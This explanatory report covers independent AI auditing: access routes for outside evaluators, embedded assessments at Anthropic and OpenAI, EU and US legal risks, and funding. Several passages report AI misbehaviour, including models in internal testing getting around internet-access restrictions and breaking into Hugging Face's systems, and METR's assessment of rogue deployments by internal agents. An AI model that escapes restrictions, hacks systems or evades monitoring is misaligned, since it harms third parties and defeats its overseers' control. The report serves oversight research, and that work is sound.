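# Protecting independent AI auditors and whistleblowers, and funding AI research outside industry control

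## Who examines AI systems from outside, and what they depend on

University researchers, nonprofit testing groups, journalists and government laboratories test and investigate artificial intelligence (AI) systems from outside the companies that build them. Employees of those companies contribute when they report a danger that their employer has kept quiet. Almost all of these people need something the company controls, such as an account, a contract, internal documents or a salary, so a company that dislikes a finding can often take away what made it possible. Lawmakers, researchers and some companies have proposed ways to reduce this dependence, through legal protection for people who test or report and through funding that does not come from AI companies.

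### The examiners

| Examiner | What they can see | Who pays them | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with an ordinary account | The released product's answers | A university, a grant or nobody | The developer, by closing the account or threatening a lawsuit |
| Journalist or civil society group | The released product, plus what sources and affected people tell them | Readers, donors or foundations | The developer, in the same ways; an editor or a funder |
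| Contracted or embedded evaluator | Sometimes unreleased models, internal documents and staff | The developer or donors | The developer, by ending the agreement or cutting text from the findings |
| Government tester | Sometimes unreleased models | Taxpayers | The developer, by declining to take part; politicians, by changing the budget or mandate |
| Employee who reports from inside | Unreleased models, records and decisions, as far as the job reaches | The developer | The developer, by dismissal or through contract terms |

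Most evaluators have no more access than any customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that only a few evaluators got early or privileged access, usually under confidential contracts. Many of the paper's authors work for evaluation groups and want the field to grow, but the finding matches those groups' descriptions of their own working conditions.

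An evaluator under contract may get access to a model before the public does, but sometimes only briefly. Apollo Research, a safety-testing group, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A few evaluators now work inside a developer's offices, an arrangement known as embedded assessment. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, began such work in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

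Government testers have more influence than a private group, but they too have relied on developers' consent. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested unreleased models and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Participation was voluntary in the arrangements that Brundage and colleagues reviewed, and only a few developers took part.

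Employees are best placed to see problems with an AI system, but they also risk the most by reporting them. Someone who works on a model may know about a failed test, or about a system that the company uses only internally and that no outsider has heard of. But that person depends on the company for wages, and the company can retaliate against a report by firing them, suing them or taking away their company shares.

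### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

Evaluation is the broadest term in use. Brundage and colleagues apply it to any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of AI systems or of the organizations that run them. Giving a chatbot a thousand medical questions and counting the wrong answers is an evaluation. Red teaming is adversarial testing, in which the tester looks for ways to make the system fail, for instance by presenting a request for a bomb recipe as a scene in a novel.

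An auditor examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims against set criteria, so that other people can rely on the claims or know that the company meets a stated standard. An audit by someone outside the company is a third-party audit. A good score on an evaluation does not provide the same assurance as an audit, because the tester may never have looked at how the company makes its decisions.

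People use the word "audit" more loosely than these definitions suggest. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR has not meant to claim that it has audited anything. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Academic researchers often call any outside test of a commercial product an audit.

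### What each level of access can answer

Black-box access lets a tester send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but not its internal workings. With an account and a good set of examples, the tester can find out, for example, whether a product makes more mistakes about dark-skinned women than about light-skinned men.

Testing a released product from outside can reveal faults, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system harmless, because a tester who finds nothing may have asked the wrong way. Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards around a released product can hide what the underlying model can do, and that limits on the number of requests can leave a tester with too few results for firm statistics.

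Access to a model's internals goes further, and specialists call it white-box access when it is complete. The examiner can inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the values it computes as it runs), and can also retrain it. An examiner can test whether the developer removed a dangerous skill or only taught the model to refuse, by retraining the model slightly and seeing whether the skill comes back.

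"Grey-box" access falls between these, but authors define it differently. Brundage and colleagues use the term for a partial view of the model, such as its written-out reasoning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a framework for investigating AI incidents, uses it for access to the logs and instructions held by the deployer, the organization that puts a model to use. Its typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator called in after an accident. Under this framework, a bank that rents a chatbot may know more about a failure than the regulator investigating it, at least until the regulator gets the logs.

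Examiners need access to a company's documents and staff to learn some things they can't learn by questioning its model, such as the basis for a claim that the model is safe. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* traces that judgment mainly to an internal survey of 16 Anthropic staff members, since most of the company's tests were already too easy for the model.

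Having one level of access does not guarantee having the others. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and study its internals, but the download does not include records of how the company decided to release it.

### The case for outside testing

The best-known official argument for outside testing is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on governing advanced AI in September 2024, and a group of scholars delivered the report the following June. Its argument starts from the limits of disclosure. Developers publish little; a 2024 transparency index gave them an average score of 15 percent for information about the effects of their models once in use. Even a perfectly open developer could publish only what it knew, and the technology is too new and is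 spreading too fast for any developer to understand all its risks.

According to this argument, outsiders can make up part of the difference because thousands of them are willing to look for faults, far more than any company employs or hires for the purpose. They also come from more places and professions than a developer's staff, so they notice different things. Journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify the harm that a technology does. Outsiders also have no commercial tie to the developer, which gives the public a reason to believe them. Bommasani and colleagues also expect that once outsiders publish and check safety practices, a company that cuts corners will stand out.

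Much of the supporting evidence is historical. Researchers at ExxonMobil modeled future global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. The episode shows that a company can know of a danger and play it down, but not that outside assessors would have changed the company's conduct. The California report says only that they could have. A smaller case gives more useful evidence that an outside test can change a product.

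In *Gender Shades* (2018), computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 80 percent of one standard collection of test photographs and 86 percent of another, so a program could score well on both and still fail many users. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a collection balanced by gender and skin type. On it, the programs misjudged lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 percent of the time. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8, 34.5 and 34.7 percent, MIT News reported.

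The programs' owners, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, all released new versions within seven months. When Buolamwini and a colleague repeated the test in August 2018, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively.

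That comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos a year earlier, and they may have been improving too. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates, which makes coincidence unlikely. The improvement was also limited to a single task, and a later US government study of other face-recognition tasks still found large differences between racial groups.

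The researchers did this with black-box access that any software developer could buy. They chose their own method and named the companies publicly. They were also able to run the test a second time, and only the second run could show whether the new versions were better.

### What makes an evaluation independent

An evaluation is independent if the evaluator chooses the methods, interprets the results and reports them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) uses a similar definition, but treats this freedom as only one of three separate conditions, all of them necessary. The evaluator must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time.

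Outside evaluators may be free to publish their conclusions but not all the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Pressure can also come from outside a contract, through financial or social ties. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess, which addresses one financial conflict. But in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the commentator SE Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

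Even an evaluator with official standing can lack the capability to test. In July 2025 several government institutes jointly tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any models. The published reports credit the leading institutes with running Kenya's tasks. National income does not explain this division of work, since Canada, a far richer country, has no documented model runs in any of the three joint exercises. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

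Continuity is easier to overlook because a lack of it doesn't harm the current study. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, studied how speech recognition changes with the amount of training data. It controlled the design, the data and the publication. A grant from the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, paid for about 20 hours on advanced graphics chips, so Sunbird could run the tests itself. Sunbird met the first two conditions, but it has documented no computing beyond that project and will need new money to test new models. Adan and colleagues still rate its independence as high, though limited by cost. None of the twelve African projects in their study documented a permanent team with its own computing and a multi-year mandate. Twelve projects are a small sample, and Africa is unusually short of computing power, but academic groups elsewhere also depend on one short-term grant after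 another.

The gap is serious for AI because the systems keep changing, so a single grant pays only for a study of a system as it was at one time. Developers often update their systems without giving evaluators a chance to re-examine them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Why legal protection and separate funding need each other

Grant money does not help researchers once a developer has closed their accounts. Many developers' terms of service forbid safety research. Bommasani and colleagues favor a safe harbor, which is a promise or legal rule that research meeting stated conditions will not lead to bans or lawsuits. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers, since both measures bring out information that developers have not chosen to publish.

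The two protections also make each other more useful. Suppose an employee reports that a company skipped its test for dangerous chemistry advice before releasing a model. If the company denies it, a regulator has one person's word against another's. An outside laboratory with a protected account can test the released model and show whether the danger is real, even if it cannot prove what happened before the release. Employees can also help auditors, who see the systems and records that a company discloses but have great difficulty establishing that nothing was left out. An employee who can speak safely may be able to tell them what is missing.

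Neither kind of legal protection funds the test. If the laboratory relies on free computing credits from the company it is investigating, the company can end the inquiry by letting the credits expire, without suing or firing anyone.

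## Getting access to a deployed system and keeping control of the audit

An outsider who wants to examine an AI system can open an ordinary account, apply to a developer's program for researchers, sign a contract with the developer, work inside the developer's offices, or use a law that requires a company to hand over data. These routes differ in how much the examiner can see and how much say the developer has over the work.

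| Route | What the examiner can test | Who approves the project | Who can withdraw access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account or paid interface | The released product | Nobody | The developer | The tester |
| Researcher access program | Usually the released product, with more questions | The developer | The developer | Usually the researcher, within the program's terms |
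| Contract for a test or audit | What the contract names, sometimes including unreleased models | The developer and the evaluator | The developer | The evaluator, but the developer may have a right to redact or approve |
| Embedded assessment | Internal systems, records and staff, within an agreed scope | The developer, which may also approve each evaluator | The developer | The evaluator, subject to redactions and sometimes delay |
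| EU Digital Services Act | Data held by a very large platform or search engine | A national regulator | That regulator | The researcher |

### Accounts and researcher programs

A tester with an ordinary account can start without anyone's permission and publish without showing the developer a draft. Most large developers also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a tester's software send thousands of questions automatically. The consumer app often adds its own instructions and filters, so its answers can differ from the API's. A study of what teenagers see should therefore use the app. Testers should record the model's version, the date and every full answer, because the developer may replace the model before anyone can repeat the test.

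A tester with only a user account can see little of what happens inside the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows exactly how a developer ran its own tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. The tester is also bound by the developer's terms of service, even though nobody at the company has approved the project.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programs that give selected researchers free API credit. Applicants describe a project, and the company decides whether to support it. The credit lets researchers put more questions to the model but does not normally give them access to its internals or the company's records. These programs suit studies that a university department could not afford and that the company does not strongly object to. Even evaluators that refuse company money may rely on this kind of help. METR has accepted no funding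 from AI companies, but it uses a significant number of free tokens, the units of text developers use to measure model usage.

### Contracts for testing and audit

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. It describes the tests as open-ended and says the outside teams use their own methods. For GPT-5, the tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and hacking. But developers usually negotiate each contract separately, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside tests.

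METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about the terms of METR's access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw written reasoning, and described how their staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission, which it calls a rogue deployment. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust.

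None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR calls this an improvement on earlier agreements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval. It sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. But each company had to approve any non-public information about it that METR disclosed. Companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before giving that approval, so readers cannot tell whether another company joined and then dropped out.

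Because contracts vary so much, some audits deserve more confidence than others. Brundage and colleagues grade that confidence on a four-level scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. A company that set out to mislead its auditor might still succeed at this level. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best current practice and recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI generally.

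An auditor at AAL-2 sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's own claims and considers risks across the whole company. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 require more independent checking, and at AAL-4 an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. According to the paper, neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, for technical and organizational reasons.

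The proposal would also protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. The company could correct factual errors before publication. A finding would lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer held.

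### Working inside the developer

The case for embedded assessment grew stronger in 2026 because some of the most serious incidents happened before a model's release. During internal testing, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations and wants this kind of work, but its point about timing is sound.

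The first attempts were small. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

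In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

#### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace under an arrangement that began in October, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and the company encourages its staff to share information with them as with colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic because the company, unlike a bank, can ask its examiners to leave.

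METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, quoted Anthropic's redaction terms, which let the company require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it finds them justified, but not reveal what was removed. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

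On November 5, METR released its first large assessment since the announcement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on it, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewing internal data on model performance, computing and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

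For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider power than the October terms describe. The work began in August, so older terms may have governed it. The redactions removed most of METR's strongest evidence. Anthropic said they were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where the argument has gaps, but they still have to trust METR's reading of the missing evidence.

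METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's judgment that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

#### OpenAI and its four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Each has its own subject:

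- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size of the team as six people, who will work within OpenAI for four months.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Within the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities.
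- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. Its pilot lasts six weeks from early December.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will use its methods to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had rejected the idea. An assessor has a conflict of interest if the company it assesses might buy it.

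| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can redact | Information in narrow preset categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can say about redactions | What they concern and whether they seem justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
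| Other limits on publication | No veto for Anthropic | Information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's assessors write their own reports, but the company can request a delay in publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the principles OpenAI published in September included time to fix problems before the findings become public. A short delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about weak management, which outsiders can't exploit.

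The best-documented OpenAI agreement matches METR's policy of taking no company money. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff are accepting payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing and supplies devices and workspace.

OpenAI's program falls furthest short of what Altman promised in the access it gives assessors to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the Apollo team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told a reporter that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees "tell you what you're missing," Von Arx said in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it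 won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The rule about confirming what employees say has a reasonable purpose, because an informal remark may be wrong. But it also lets OpenAI block publication of the evidence it has most reason to fear. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how that limits Apollo's conclusions, but not what the employee said.

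#### Safeguards and their costs

Charnock and colleagues recommend more generous terms than either company has offered to all its evaluators. Assessors would get the same access as senior alignment researchers or employees who do similar risk assessments. They would get anything else they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. The assessment would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and the assessors could take serious unresolved problems to the board and, eventually, to a government body.

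At a minimum, the assessors would cover three areas:

- whether the company's monitoring catches harmful behavior by its internal AI agents, and whether staff act on the warnings
- whether those agents can get around the restrictions on them
- whether the models themselves behave as intended throughout development.

Evaluators who work in a company's offices will see secrets unrelated to their assignment. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could supervise visitors, seat them away from unrelated work, restrict what they take off the premises and vet them in advance. Each measure also makes it easier for the company to watch its auditors, and employees with something awkward to report may avoid a supervised evaluator.

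Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year come to know the systems well, but they also make friends there, which can weaken their independence. Bank supervisors deal with this by rotating their resident examiners. AI evaluators could do the same, but some of the knowledge that made embedding worthwhile would be lost. Frequent rotation would also be difficult because very few people can do this work at present, and many of the likely replacements have friends at the same companies.

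### AEF-1 and the Transluce pilot

OpenAI is right that embedded assessment has no settled standard, but there is an early standard for outside evaluation in general. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for the evaluator's independence, its access to the system, and its openness about the results and the terms of the work. Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. The standard's lead author, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, so Transluce will be assessing itself against a standard its own staff helped write.

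The pilot looks fairly strong on independence. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report. OpenAI must still approve each member of the embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. These are legitimate grounds, but a company could also use them to keep out a persistent critic.

Access is more limited. The team will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and the models' raw written reasoning. It can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests. It has to ask for anything more, and OpenAI decides. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

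The pilot's best and worst terms both concern openness. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This discourages OpenAI from refusing, because readers will know. But Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models, even though a large part of the reason for embedding is to examine what outsiders normally cannot see. Those results will go only to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee, which is an oversight body but belongs to the organization under assessment.

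### Access that a law compels

Some laws now require outside assessment without giving outsiders a right to carry it out. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers of advanced AI to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, as Charnock and colleagues note. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. In both cases, the developer chooses the evaluator. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but researchers cannot apply for that access.

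Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, researchers can start the process themselves. The article covers very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates when they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. In July 2025 the Commission adopted detailed rules, called a delegated act, that created the procedure for requesting non-public data. The rules have applied since October 29, 2025.

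1. The researcher applies through the Commission's online portal, naming the data and explaining how the study would help people understand a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to minors or to elections. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge.
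2. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides on the application, normally within 80 working days. For many American companies this is the Irish regulator. If it approves, it grants the applicant the status of a vetted researcher for that project and sends the company a formal request.
3. The company has 15 days to ask for a change to the request. It may do so only if it does not have the data, or if access would create significant risks to security or to confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator decides whether the objection is valid.
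4. The company provides the data under the conditions in the request, which may confine the researcher to a secure computing environment. The regulator can end the access if the researcher no longer meets the requirements.

A separate rule in Article 40 covers data that is publicly accessible on a designated service. Researchers at nonprofit organizations can also use this rule, and they do not need a regulator's approval for each project.

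Article 40 applies to a service only after the Commission designates it, however many users it has. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation, but at the start of 2026 no stand-alone chatbot was on the Commission's list. Article 40 is easier to apply to a chatbot inside a designated service. X is a designated platform, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly handled the risks of adding the chatbot Grok. A researcher could use the same reasoning to request data on how people use Grok on X, although the regulator might not agree.

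Under Article 40, even a successful applicant gets data but no right to test the model. Records of what a chatbot told its users can show how often it gave dangerous advice, but not what it would do in situations that have not yet come up.

### Why developers limit access

Developers worry first about security, since anyone with access to an unreleased model is another target for thieves. Two incidents at METR lend this concern some support. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it calls both incidents near misses and has since spent more on security (METR, 2026).

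Evaluators can address security concerns in two main ways. The first is to restrict who knows what. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by code name. The second is to work on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work allows stronger physical controls than remote testing, so security concerns are a reason to give evaluators on-site access as well as a reason for caution.

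Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the evidence that matters most to a risk assessment may also be the most useful to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already show such material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict conditions. The comparison works for what auditors should see, but less well for what the public should see. Financial auditors check accounts against accepted rules, so readers can rely on a short opinion without seeing the invoices.

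AI safety has no comparable rules. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and that a good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test. Cotra thinks the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on experts' private judgment. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, and its argument counts against METR's own redacted reports as well as against the companies.

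User privacy is a weak reason to refuse an audit, because much of what an auditor needs, such as safety tests and records of decisions, contains no user data. Conversations do need protection, since they can contain medical details or confessions. If an audit requires them, the developer can remove names and let the auditor read a sample on a company computer. The developer could also run the auditor's analysis itself and share only the totals, but then the auditor would have to trust that the company ran it correctly.

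Charnock and colleagues say developers are also likely to worry that an auditor will discover improprieties, which could damage a company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. Clear rules on publication can make this risk more predictable, but they should still allow auditors to publish findings that embarrass the company. Otherwise the audit would be of little use to anyone else.

### When an auditor has lost control

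A veto over publication is the clearest sign that an auditor has lost control, but a company can shape an audit without one. It might choose the tests, supply only transcripts it has already reviewed, or approve only the employees least likely to complain. An auditor can still produce an honest report under these limits if it can disclose them. If the contract forbids disclosure, readers will mistake a narrow finding for a broad one.

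The auditor's own caution is harder to see from outside. After its pilot with the four developers, METR said that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that this had affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It was also slow to object to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. METR stands by its conclusions, and few evaluators have been this frank. But customers, investors and regulators would often want the comparisons it avoided.

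An auditor has the most bargaining power before the work starts, when the company wants to announce the partnership and has not yet seen any bad results. That is the time to settle who can end the audit, what the company may redact and how long it may delay a report. Publishing these terms straight away also helps. Transluce released its terms before its staff began work at OpenAI, so people will notice if the promised report never appears.

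## Checking the legal risks before testing begins

A tester who opens an ordinary account accepts terms set solely by the developer, and several laws also apply. The United States has no general legal protection for good-faith testing of AI, so a team has to check each possible legal claim separately. Most of the risks are small for a careful study of a public chatbot, but they grow quickly if the tester bypasses a technical barrier, continues after the company has objected, or handles real people's data.

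| Source of liability | What triggers it | Who can act | Main defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Automated use, false sign-up details, extra accounts or attempts to get around filters, where the terms forbid them | The developer, without going to court | Advance permission; otherwise only an appeal to the company |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering a computer, or part of one, without authorization | Federal prosecutors; anyone with a qualifying loss, usually at least $5,000 in a year | The system was open to the tester; the company suffered no technical harm |
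| Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Getting around a technical lock on a copyrighted work | Anyone the act injures; federal prosecutors if the person acted willfully and for profit | The barrier was not an access control; an exemption applies |
| Breach of contract | Breaking terms that the tester accepted | The developer | No valid agreement; no loss that the law compensates |
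| Trade secret law | Obtaining a secret by improper means, or revealing it despite a duty of confidence | The secret's owner; federal prosecutors in cases of theft | The information was not secret; the tester worked it out lawfully |
| Privacy law | Collecting or publishing information about real people | Regulators; in some cases the people themselves | Consent; a research exemption; invented data |
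| Defamation | Publishing a false statement of fact that damages a reputation | The company or a person the report names | Truth; opinion based on disclosed facts; reasonable care |

### Terms of service

An account ban is the most likely consequence of a test that annoys a developer. It is also the hardest to fight, because the company needs no court order and may not have to explain its decision. Reid Southen, a film concept artist, lost several Midjourney accounts while checking whether the image generator would reproduce frames from well-known films.

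Before starting, a team should save a dated copy of the terms, since companies revise them, and note which rules the study might break. Asking for permission can settle the matter, but a written refusal makes it much harder to argue later that the team believed it was allowed to proceed.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986 to punish hacking. The act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Prosecutors and companies long argued that anyone who broke a website's terms had exceeded their authorized access, a reading that could make it a federal crime to sign up under a false name.

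The Supreme Court rejected much of this argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a license plate database after a man offered him money for the result. Department policy allowed searches only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that Van Buren had not violated the CFAA. It reasoned that a person exceeds authorized access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, which the majority described as a question of whether the gates are up or down. Van Buren was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose.

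In a footnote, the Court left open whether a gate must be a technical barrier, such as a password, or whether a contract term is enough. This is the main uncertainty for AI testers, whose projects often break a written rule without bypassing a technical barrier.

A federal trial judge had addressed that question a year earlier, in a case about research similar to an AI bias test. The computer scientists in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to see whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. The sites' terms banned false accounts, so the researchers sued the government over the threat of prosecution. Judge John Bates ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms was not a crime under the CFAA's access provision. The planned research was therefore lawful under that provision, so he dismissed the case. Other judges may find his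 reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

Testing carries more legal risk once the company has objected directly. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that breaking terms of use is not by itself enough to violate the CFAA. But Power Ventures kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, and the court held that it lacked authorization from then on. Although Power Ventures was a business and the decision came before *Van Buren*, a research team that opens new accounts after such a letter is taking a serious risk.

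#### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The department defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make products and their users safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

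Testing for bias doesn't fit this definition well. A chatbot that gives worse advice to one ethnic group has a serious fault, but the fault does harm without anyone breaking into the system. Geiger and Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, list discrimination, inaccuracy and toxic output among the faults that existing protections for security research may not cover. Companies' own vulnerability reporting programs usually leave them out too.

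Another part of the policy is more useful to bias testers. Under it, prosecutors should not treat breaking a term of service as sufficient grounds for federal charges. One example is creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, the classic settings for discrimination tests. Medical chatbots are not among the examples, but the reasoning extends to them easily.

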